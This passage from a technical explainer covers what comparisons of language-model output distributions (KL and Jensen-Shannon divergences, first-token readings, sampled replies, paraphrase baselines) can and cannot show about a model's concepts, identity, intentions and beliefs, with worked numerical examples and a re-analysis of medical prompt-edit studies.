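# What the output distributions of language models can and cannot show about their concepts and beliefs

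## What an output distribution is and what a difference between two of them measures

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Researchers also use these probabilities as evidence about the model itself. They change something in the text, such as the sex of a patient in a medical question or the label that marks who wrote a message, and measure how much the probabilities change. They then infer from the size of the change that the model has a certain concept, treats some text as its own, follows a plan or holds a belief. The measurement is precise and fairly easy to make, but the inference is much harder to defend. Whether it is valid depends first on what a difference between two sets of probabilities measures.

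### Tokens, prompts and roles

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has 100,277 of them, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025). The prompt is the whole sequence of tokens that the model receives. The model uses it to compute a hidden state, a list of numbers (often several thousand) at the last position of the text. It then multiplies this list by a matrix to get a score for each token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The result is the output distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1.

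To produce text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Computing this probability doesn't require generating any text. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) fix the responses in advance and compute how probable each one is under a given prompt, so random sampling doesn't affect the comparison.

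Developers usually build language models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters until it predicts a very large body of text as well as possible, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that this further training typically covers only the assistant's side of a conversation and may select outputs for task performance or human approval instead of likelihood as text. In a base model, a probability of 0.80 on "Yes" is therefore an estimate of how often text of that kind continues with "Yes". In a post-trained model, it also reflects what the developers rewarded.

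Post-trained models receive conversations through a chat template, a fixed format whose markers separate the messages and label each one with a role: System for standing instructions, User for the person's messages, and Assistant for the model's replies. The markers are tokens like any others and are part of the prompt. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) place the same message in each of the three roles, so that only the markers around it differ.

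### Entropy and two divergences

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. If P gives token v the probability P(v), then

H(P) = −Σ P(v) ln P(v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and raising e to the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, Asvin G. and Lindsey found a median of 0.02 nats per token on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. That is the equivalent of about 1.02 equally likely tokens in the replies and 5.7 on the web text.

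Comparing two distributions takes a divergence, a number for how far apart they are that is zero only when they are identical. The best known comes from a 1951 paper by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* gives its general form as the average of a log ratio. Let P be the output distribution under the original prompt and Q the one under the edited prompt. Then

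KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)].

The weights in this average come from P, so KL(Q ‖ P) is in general a different number, and a study has to state which of the two it uses. KL has no upper limit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both inconveniences by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 nats. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), a critique of experiments that edit prompts, gives its range as 0 to 1, which is the same range in base-2 logarithms. Figures from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same base.

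Suppose a model receives one of two prompts, and an observer who knows both output distributions sees one sampled token, v, but not the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds on the original prompt by P(v)/Q(v), which adds ln [P(v)/Q(v)] to the log odds. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average amount added when the model received the original prompt. It therefore measures how much evidence one sampled token gives, on average, about which of the two prompts the model received.

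### A worked example

Take a question that a model can answer only with "Yes" or "No", and let the probabilities be 0.80 and 0.20. An edit to the prompt changes them to 0.70 and 0.30. Each "Yes" now counts in favour of the original prompt by ln(0.80/0.70) = 0.1335 nats, and each "No" counts against it by ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.4055 nats. Under the original prompt "Yes" comes up four times in five, so the average is

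0.80 × 0.1335 − 0.20 × 0.4055 = 0.0257 nats.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the same two distributions is 0.0067 nats.

To get a feeling for the size, convert it into answers. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.00 nats. An observer who starts from even odds needs about 116 independent answers, each sampled afresh from the same prompt, before the expected evidence reaches that level. And this is only the expectation. Single answers vary so much that in roughly one series of 116 out of ten, the total would still point to the wrong prompt. (Within a longer response the log ratios of successive tokens add up, so a long text can give its prompt away even if each token contributes very little.)

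A researcher who can read the probabilities directly can tell 0.80 from 0.70 after running each prompt once, without sampling many answers. This is the main advantage of working with output distributions. It also means that a shift no user would notice in a hundred answers can appear as a clear difference in a results table.

| "Yes" after the edit (0.80 before) | KL, nats | Jensen-Shannon, nats | Answers until expected odds of 20 to 1 | Entropy after the edit (0.50 before) |
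|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0070 | 0.0018 | about 428 | 0.56 |
| 0.70 | 0.0257 | 0.0067 | about 116 | 0.61 |
| 0.88 | 0.0259 | 0.0060 | about 116 | 0.37 |

Moving the probability of "Yes" by five percentage points instead of ten cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, and halving any small change has about the same effect. Li and colleagues write the divergence as approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is the difference between the two hidden states at the last layer and F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output distribution is to movement in each direction. Because this is quadratic in δ, a divergence four times as large may come from a displacement twice as large.

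More important for interpretation, the edit that lowers "Yes" to 0.70 and the edit that raises it to 0.88 have almost equal KL divergences, even though they have opposite effects on the answer. Yang and colleagues describe such measures as unsigned and recommend a regression on the signed change in output wherever the direction matters. Entropy separates these two edits because one spreads the probabilities out and the other concentrates them. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability, so 0.80 on "Yes" and 0.80 on "No" have the same entropy.

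The same problem arises with generated text. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave models conversations with indirect hints about the user's race, gender or age, then asked for five film recommendations. They used a distance between plot summaries to measure how far each list had moved from the one given in a neutral conversation, and separately counted how many of the films matched a stereotype of the group hinted at. They needed both measures because a list can change a great deal without becoming more stereotyped.

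### Why almost any edit leaves a trace

A divergence above zero shows that the edit changed the output distribution at least slightly. This is not very informative, because there are good theoretical reasons to think that almost all edits do so.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about transformers, the architecture of the models discussed here. If a transformer starts from random parameters and is trained by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, any two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last position. For a fixed pair of prompts, the squared distance between the two states is an analytic (very smooth) function of the parameters, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The paper rules out the first case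 by constructing a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states. Training does not undo this, because gradient steps cannot move a continuous distribution of parameters onto a set of measure zero. The researchers also tested 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same state in any model they tested.

The theorem concerns hidden states, while a divergence compares probabilities. Nazir and colleagues connect the two through the logarithms of ratios between token probabilities, which are a linear function of the hidden state. If the matrix of that function has full rank, different states must give different output distributions. Two different prompts could still give the same distribution if someone built a model in which two tokens have exactly the same internal vector, or if the computer's rounding removed the difference. By default, though,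 we should expect a divergence above zero between two different prompts, whatever the edit means, although neither result puts a lower limit on its size.

Several groups have in effect built the observer from the thought experiment above. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that the probabilities for the next token hold a surprising amount of information about the text before it. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat, an older Meta model. The second model recovered 24 percent of the test prompts word for word from the probabilities at a single step, and 51 percent from 64 successive steps. The rate at 64 steps was only 13 percent on conversational prompts from a different collection, so the information is not always easy to extract.

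Edits that add little or no relevant content also change the output. Oyama and colleagues repeated the prompt, which adds no information, and the probabilities of their fixed responses shifted systematically across models. Li and colleagues changed one ordinary word in a sentence before a message. In models that showed no sign of distinguishing their own messages from other people's, this changed the next-token predictions, at the median, 81 percent as much as moving the message from the User role to the Assistant role did.

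A divergence greater than zero is therefore informative only when compared with the divergence that harmless changes to the same prompt produce. According to Yang and colleagues, studies of this kind routinely assume instead, often without stating it, that any non-zero divergence reflects the factor the researcher meant to change.

### Four kinds of claim

Even a divergence well above that baseline describes only how outputs differ between two prompts. Researchers usually want to draw one of four kinds of conclusions about the model itself. It helps to keep these separate, because one could be true of a model while the others are false. For example, a model might answer arithmetic questions correctly without treating any text as its own.

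A claim that a model has a *concept* is a claim that its output depends on a meaning, however that meaning is worded. If a model has a concept of a patient's sex in this sense, its diagnoses change in the same way whether the prompt conveys the sex through a pronoun, a title or an explicit statement. A divergence alone cannot establish this, because any single edit changes both the meaning and the wording.

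A claim about *identity* is a claim that the model treats some material as its own. This definition is functional and leaves open whether the model has any experience of being itself, a question that Li and colleagues also set aside. If the model's output distribution changes when the same message moves from the User role to the Assistant role, that does not establish the claim, because the role markers also change, and they can affect the output as any other tokens can.

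To say that a model has an *intention* is to claim that a state fixed in advance guides its later output. Asvin G. and Lindsey make such a claim when they report that post-trained models settle on the topic of an open-ended reply before producing its first token. A divergence alone cannot show this, because a model that works out each token with nothing fixed in advance will also give different probabilities after different prompts.

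*Belief*, or truth-tracking, requires the probability of "Yes" to be high when the proposition in question is true and low when it is false. A divergence compares two outputs without reference to the facts, so a shift of 0.0257 nats may take the model towards the truth or away from it. Strictly speaking, belief requires more than truth-tracking, because a degree of belief attaches to a proposition, while an output probability attaches to a token. Both *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) and *Are language models rational?* (2024) treat this gap as the main obstacle to inferring degrees of belief from output probabilities.

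## Choosing which probabilities to read and how to compare them

A reply of 200 tokens comes from 200 output distributions, one for each position, so anyone comparing two prompts has to decide which distributions to read. The usual choices are the first token of the answer, a fixed list of possible answers, every position of the same text appended to each prompt, and complete sampled replies. The same edit to a prompt can appear to have a very large effect under one choice and none under another.

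### The first token of the answer

Reading the first token's probabilities takes only one run per prompt and leaves no free text to interpret. It works well when the model begins its reply with the answer and the answer is a single token, such as "Yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

Post-trained models often begin a reply with something other than an option letter, such as "Sure" or a refusal. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to six post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option in the written reply. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two differed in 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 percent for the largest. Refusals account for only part of this. On MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge,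 the smallest model scored 41.0 percent by its written answers and 34.9 percent by its first tokens. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable first-token option was C about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also change less when researchers alter the question, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers agreed anyway.

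Newer models have the same problem. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gives its most probable opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most probable about 0.0000003. Forcing the model to start with one of the less probable openings hardly changed the share of correct solutions. In the base version, whose probabilities are more spread out, the share fell from 70.0 percent with the first opening to 55.3 percent with the twentieth. Suppose an edit to the prompt makes two openings swap probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005. The KL divergence is then 5.2 nats, about two hundred times that of lowering the probability of "Yes" from 0.80 to 0.70, even though the solution may be equally good.

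Even when the first token is a valid option letter, it may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. The paper proposes a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer as if the model had written it. After "My answer is", the next token is much more likely to be the answer. But the probabilities then describe a reply that the model might never have begun. If the model would normally have refused, the prefill may hide that.

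### A fixed list of answers

Researchers who care only about certain answers usually discard the other tokens and renormalise, dividing each answer's probability by the total for those answers. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) did this with prompts such as a description of a fair die that ends "The die lands on face". The models could pick 1/6 as the right probability in a multiple-choice question, but their renormalised next-token probabilities strongly favoured face 1. Renormalising makes sense here because the probabilities are compared with a distribution over only the six faces.

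What it hides can be written down exactly. Let m be the total probability of the listed answers under the original prompt. Then the full divergence has three parts:

KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(listed or not) + m × KL(among listed answers) + (1 − m) × KL(among all other tokens).

Renormalising keeps only the middle divergence and drops its weight, so it can hide a large change. Suppose "Yes" and "No" have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 before an edit, and 0.08 and 0.02 after it, because a token that begins a refusal now has 0.90. The renormalised distributions are identical, so their divergence is zero, although the full divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Renormalising can also exaggerate a change when m, the total probability of the two answers, is small. If m is 0.01, a renormalised shift from 0.80 to 0.70 looks as large as it would if m were 1, but it concerns only one reply in a hundred. A study that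 renormalises should therefore also report m for both prompts.

Comparing the probabilities of a fixed list of answers can mislead when one answer has several wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model may give much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is equally correct but isn't on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" the higher probability if the right option is written "U.S. of A."

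Their correction divides the probability of each option after the full question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "because" instead of "The bar closed because". Options that are rare everywhere are then no longer at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, but lowered it on the easier questions of ARC, another science test, from 73.5 to 63.3 percent.

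*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing wordings cannot change the top answer if the total probability of all strings outside the list is less than the gap between the two leading options. If those options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, the condition holds when the strings outside the list total less than 0.20.

That condition keeps the ranking correct, but a divergence can still mislead. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.79, "yes" 0.01 and "No" 0.20, and an edit changes these to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The edit has only moved probability between two capitalisations of the same answer, but the KL divergence is 0.50 nats. A researcher who reads only "Yes" and "No" and renormalises would report that the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's variants before comparing correctly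 shows no change. Variants that differ only by a leading space matter just as much. "A" with and without a space before it are different tokens in many vocabularies, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that published evaluations handle this space inconsistently.

### Every position of a shared text

Many questions have no one-token answer. For these, a researcher can feed the model the same finished reply after each prompt and compare the two output distributions at every position. This shows where in the reply the edit to the prompt matters, and it requires no sampling, as with the fixed responses that Oyama and colleagues used. The method in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) similarly passes a fixed text through a model and uses the distribution at each position to judge whether that model could have written it.

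The meaning of the result depends on where the text came from. If the model sampled the text under the original prompt, the sum of the KL divergences at all positions, averaged over many such texts, equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole replies. This equality fails for text from any other source, and the model may then be predicting from words it would almost never have produced.

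A shared text can also hide the effect under study. If it begins "Yes, because", it already contains the decision, and the model will predict much the same continuation after both prompts. Averaging over positions makes this worse. If the two distributions diverge by 1 nat at one position in a 200-token text and agree everywhere else, the mean is only 0.005 nats, so a study should report the values by position as well as the mean.

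### Complete sampled replies

To learn what users would receive, a researcher has to let the model write complete replies, many times for each prompt, and count the final answers. This matters most for reasoning models, which are post-trained to write out their working before they answer. Their probability of answering "Yes" is

P(Yes | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(Yes | prompt, r),

where the sum runs over every possible working r. Suppose half the workings lead to "Yes" with probability 0.99 and the other half to "No" with probability 0.99. The true probability of "Yes" is 0.50, but someone who reads the answer token after a single working will find either 0.99 or 0.01. Reading the first token of the reply is no better, since it only shows how the working begins.

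Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested how much a model's final answer depends on the earlier text of its reply. They took a reply from GPT-3.5 and, at each position, restarted the model many times from each fairly probable next token, recording the final answers. For one question about an actress, the correct answer was the most common until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended in a wrong name. They found such forks in many replies, some at punctuation marks or seemingly unimportant words. The probabilities at the final answer token don't reveal these forks, because the preceding text has nearly determined the answer.

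Sampling has its own drawbacks. Researchers must extract the answer from each reply, and Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching classified only 55 percent of replies correctly, against 99 percent for a model they trained on annotated examples. The results also depend on the temperature T, the number that divides all token scores before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 become 0.94 and 0.06, and the KL divergence for the edit that lowers "Yes" to 0.70 rises from 0.026 to 0.045 nats.

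Sampled answers and first-token readings differ even when the model always answers in one token. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 and "No" the rest, picking the most probable token always gives "Yes", while sampling at temperature 1 gives "No" one time in five. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares ways of testing whether models use the right pronouns for people, derives how often two such methods must disagree from how dominant the most probable token is. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, points out that this source of disagreement disappears at temperature 0.

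### What the interface allows

Researchers can take all of these readings from open models, which they can run themselves, but companies that sell access to a model decide how many probabilities to return. In 2023 OpenAI stopped returning the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. *MORABLES* reports that OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, while *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports a maximum of five for ChatGPT and none for Google's Gemini at the time.

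Twenty tokens are usually enough to rank four option letters, but not to compute the full KL divergence. The researcher can compute a lower bound by keeping the tokens that appear in both lists, merging all others into one category, and calculating KL over these categories. This is a lower bound because merging cannot increase the divergence. If the interface returns no probabilities, the researcher must estimate them by sampling, which introduces the error described below.

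### Measuring probabilities or asking the model

Instead of choosing and comparing probabilities, one could ask the model directly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether the two methods give the same result, using knowledge of language as the test case. To see whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject, one can feed it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", or quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next.

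They made this comparison with three wordings of the question, on three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. The tasks were to predict the last word of 606 sentences, to choose the plausible ending in 395 pairs (for example, an archer releases an arrow or an interview), and to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 735 pairs. The grammar task presented the sentences first one at a time and then side by side. Direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every case. The correlation between the two methods also weakened as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. In a small Mandarin trial, however, asking did better on side-by-side grammar, with an accuracy of 0.8 compared with 0.6 for direct measurement.

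Their main conclusion is that a wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the knowledge being tested. To answer correctly, a model must have learned the rule, understand the question, apply the rule to a quoted sentence and report the result in the required form. Failing at any of these produces the same wrong answer. For instance, a model might choose the first option whatever it contains. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore presents each pair in both orders and reports how often the choice stays the same.

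Later work has confirmed that the methods differ but has reversed their ranking for large models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and asking was more accurate for models of that size or larger. Both methods scored well, but they agreed poorly on individual sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, which suggests that the answers don't come from special access to those probabilities. As Song and colleagues acknowledge, this is a null result, and other models or settings might give a different one.

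Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case where direct measurement does much worse than prompting. He tested 17 models on where emphasis belongs in a sentence, such as "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" in reply to a question about who received the book. Direct measurement beat chance in every model, but the three best results, between 91 and 95 percent, all came from asking large models to choose between two sentences. He attributes the gap to noise in the direct comparison, because models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted and both sentences are therefore improbable as output. To test this, he replaced the usual emphasis with random strings of symbols. As he predicted, accuracy fell more for direct measurement than for the choice between sentences. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026)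 also found lower scores for direct measurement in nearly all its tests, which concern inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all".

A low score by direct measurement therefore doesn't prove missing knowledge any more than a wrong answer to a question does. A high score doesn't settle what the model has learned either. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) objects that training maximises the likelihood of text, so a higher probability for the grammatical sentence may reflect only that such sentences are more common. Some questions also have no direct version. When "he" in a sentence could refer to either John or Bill, both readings have the same next token, as *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) notes, so only a question can separate them. Direct measurement suits claims about what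 a model tends to write, while claims about what it will answer require asking it, in both orders and in several wordings.

### Divergences, flips and log-odds

There are three common ways to compare the probabilities before and after an edit. A divergence measures the size of the change. A flip rate measures how often the answer changes. The change in log-odds, ln [P(Yes)/P(No)] after the edit minus its value before, gives both the size and the direction of the change.

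| "Yes" before and after | KL, nats | Change in log-odds | Most probable answer flips | Chance that one sampled answer from each prompt differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 | 0 | no | 0.320 |
| 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.0257 | −0.54 | no | 0.380 |
| 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.0259 | +0.61 | no | 0.272 |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.0201 | −0.40 | yes | 0.505 |
| 0.99 → 0.999 | 0.0141 | +2.31 | no | 0.011 |

Flips of the most probable answer are easy to understand and matter to users, but they depend on how close the answer's probability was to 0.50 before the prompt was edited. A change from 0.55 to 0.45 causes a flip, while a change from 0.80 to 0.70 doesn't, although it is larger in log-odds. Flips between sampled answers are a worse measure. If the probability of "Yes" is 0.80, two answers sampled from the same unedited prompt differ 32 percent of the time, and an edit that makes "Yes" more probable can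 bring the rate below 32 percent.

Log-odds show whether an edit favours "Yes" or "No", which a divergence cannot do. They also change substantially when probabilities near 0 or 1 shift slightly. For example, raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the probability of "No" to a tenth of its previous value. However, the researcher must choose two answers in advance and will miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens, including a shift towards refusal. Opposite effects on different questions also cancel in the average. If an edit raises the log-odds by 0.5 on half the questions and lowers them by 0.5 on the rest, the mean change in log-odds is zero, but the mean divergence is not.

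For most studies, it is therefore best to report both a divergence over the full vocabulary, to detect any change, and signed log-odds, to see whether the change is in the predicted direction. Reversing the direction of KL can change the result considerably. In the last row of the table, KL from the edited to the original distribution is 0.0067 nats, less than half the value shown.

### The error from sampling

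Divergences estimated from samples are too high on average. If two sets of 100 answers are drawn from the same distribution, with probability 0.80 on "Yes" and 0.20 on "No", one set might by chance contain 83 "Yes" answers and the other 77. The true divergence is zero, but the estimate is positive whenever the sets differ and is never negative, so the errors don't average out.

The size of the error follows from the approximation for small changes, KL ≈ d² / [2p(1 − p)], where d is the difference between the two observed shares of "Yes" and p is the true probability of "Yes". With n answers in each set, the expected value of d² is 2p(1 − p)/n, so the expected KL estimate is about 1/n, or 0.01 nats for n = 100. With k possible answers it is about (k − 1)/n, or 0.04 nats for five options and the same n.

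About one in twenty comparisons between identical distributions would give an estimate above 0.038 nats, which is more than the true divergence of 0.0257 nats for the edit that lowers "Yes" from 0.80 to 0.70. With 1,000 answers in each set, the expected error falls to 0.001 nats. Averaging over more questions doesn't reduce it, because the estimate for each question is too high by about the same amount. Rare answers can also make the estimated KL infinite. An answer with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 37 percent of sets of 100, and the estimate is infinite if the answer appears in the first set but not the second. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite in this case, though its estimates are also too high.

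The simplest check is to draw two sets from the original prompt and report the estimated divergence between them next to the main result.

### What a study should state

To let others interpret or repeat a comparison of output distributions, its authors should state:

- the positions they read, with the exact wording of any prefill and the origin of any shared text
- the tokens they counted as each answer, whether they renormalised, and the total probability of those tokens under each prompt
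- the temperature, including for probabilities they read directly
- the direction of any KL divergence and the base of the logarithm
- the number of sampled answers per prompt, with the divergence between two sets from the same prompt

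## Setting a baseline with harmless changes to the prompt

Comparing two sets of answers to the same prompt accounts for sampling error, but not for a model's general sensitivity to wording. Accounting for that sensitivity requires comparing the effect of the edit under study with the effect of a harmless change to the same prompt.

Yang and colleagues made this comparison on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those where the patient's sex is clinically relevant. When they swapped every gendered word ("he" for "she", "male" for "female"), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions. When they instead had another model reword one randomly chosen sentence in each question, the DeepSeek model changed its answer to 14.1 percent. The difference is well within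 chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9 percent figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

A larger DeepSeek model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the swap and 6.0 percent after the rewording. The swap may have a small effect of its own here (p = 0.038), but the evidence is weak. Two models were each tested on these questions with two measures, and none of the four results remains significant after correcting for the number of tests.

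### Why every edit is a compound treatment

Changing an attribute in a prompt also changes the tokens. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's sex, but the two words also differ in how often they appear in the training text and which words usually appear near them. Other ways of conveying the patient's sex might affect the output differently. Epidemiologists call an intervention that bundles several things together a compound treatment.

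The bundle can include other attributes as well as wording. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model for short stories about a day in the life of a doctor. The doctor was a woman in 73 percent of the stories, but a man in 99 percent when they added the surname Smith to the prompt. A researcher who used surnames to vary a character's ethnic background would therefore also vary the character's sex.

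In causal inference, the assumption that such differences don't matter is called treatment variation irrelevance. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, explain it with an imaginary trial in which people cycle 30 miles a week to lose weight. Some ride on hills and others on flat ground, and the researchers don't know who rode where. Some people would lose weight only on hills, where they have to work hard, and others only on flat ground, where they ride faster. For these people, cycling has no single effect, and the trial's average result depends on how many of them rode on each kind of ground. The assumption holds only if each person would respond the same way to both. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, count it among the standard assumptions behind definitions of a causal effect, although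 researchers often make it without saying so.

"The effect of the patient's sex on the diagnosis" is likewise undefined until someone specifies the wording. According to Schwartz and colleagues, all studies violate the assumption to some extent, and defining the treatment more narrowly reduces the problem but makes the result harder to generalise. For example, an experimenter who studied only the swap of "male" for "female" in one sentence would learn only about that swap. Experimenters can also convey the attribute in many wordings and check that the effect stays the same. Yang and colleagues instead measure the effect of a change of wording by itself and test whether the edit under study has a larger effect.

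### Building matched paraphrases

Their main example is a re-analysis of *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares language models with clinicians on altered descriptions of patients. The original paper concluded that changes to gender markers and to style influenced the models' treatment decisions more than the clinicians'. The re-analysis uses 100 of these descriptions. Some are GPT-4 summaries of cancer patients, and others are health questions from Reddit. Two post-trained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered three yes-or-no questions about each description: can the patient manage at home, should the patient visit a clinic, and does the case need resources such as laboratory tests or a referral?

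There were four edits. Two concerned gender (swapping all gendered words, or removing them) and two concerned style (adding uncertainty with phrases such as "I think", or adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamation marks). For each edit to each description, Yang and colleagues built a paraphrase of the original that changed about as many tokens:

1. Count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited version, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
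2. Ask a language model (they used GPT-5.2) to paraphrase the original, keeping the meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the share it actually changed, report this back to the model and let it try again, up to 50 times, until the two shares differ by no more than half a percentage point.
4. If no attempt comes that close, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

One 58-token description came from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed only one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

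Paraphrases need to change about the same share of tokens as the edit being tested, because larger paraphrases cause more flips. Raising the share of changed tokens from 5 to 60 percent increased the smaller model's flip rate from 6 to 14 percent on the question about managing at home, and from 5 to 13 percent on the question about visiting a clinic. If a researcher compared a gender swap that changes 3 percent of the tokens with paraphrases that change 20 percent, the swap would look more harmless than it is. Comparing a long edit with short paraphrases would exaggerate the edit's effect.

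Short edits are easy to match with paraphrases of the same size. For the two gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. The style edits typically changed more than half the tokens, and most of their paraphrases fell short of the target, some by a wide margin. Making the sneezing patient's description colourful took 222 token changes, nearly four times its length, and the best paraphrase reached only 142. A paraphrase that changes too little makes the baseline too low. A null result is therefore fairly convincing when a style edit's effect doesn't exceed that baseline, but an effect that does exceed it should be interpreted more cautiously.

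### The paired test

Each item now has an original prompt, an edited prompt and a paraphrase. For item i, compute the divergence between the original and the edited prompt, and subtract the divergence between the original and the paraphrase:

Dᵢ = d(original, edited) − d(original, paraphrase),

where d is either the KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the edit does no more than rewording, the mean of Dᵢ should be zero or below. A one-sided paired t-test divides the observed mean by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the Dᵢ divided by √n. Subtracting within each item is useful because a model is far more certain about some questions than about others, and an uncertain item tends to move a lot under both changes.

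Suppose 100 questions give a mean difference of 0.010 nats with a standard deviation of 0.040. The standard error is 0.004, so t = 2.5 and p is about 0.007, which would be significant at the 5 percent level if this were the only test. With twelve independent tests at that level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46 percent even if no edit has any effect beyond rewording. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues have four edits and three questions, which makes twelve tests for each measure and model, so they require p below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. The result in this example would not meet that threshold.

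A flip rate is a single number for the whole set of questions, so the researcher can't run a t-test on it and can use a bootstrap instead. This means drawing 100 items at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and calculating how much the flip rate for the edit exceeds that for the paraphrase. After 1,000 such draws, the p-value is the share of draws in which the excess was zero or less. The researcher must draw each item's edited version and paraphrase as a pair, because drawing them separately would make the result noisier.

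It helps to calculate beforehand how small an effect such a test can detect. With 100 items and a significance threshold of 0.004, the true mean of Dᵢ has to be about 0.35 standard deviations (0.014 nats in the example) for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. With 1,000 items, about 0.11 standard deviations is enough.

### What remained of the MedPerturb effects

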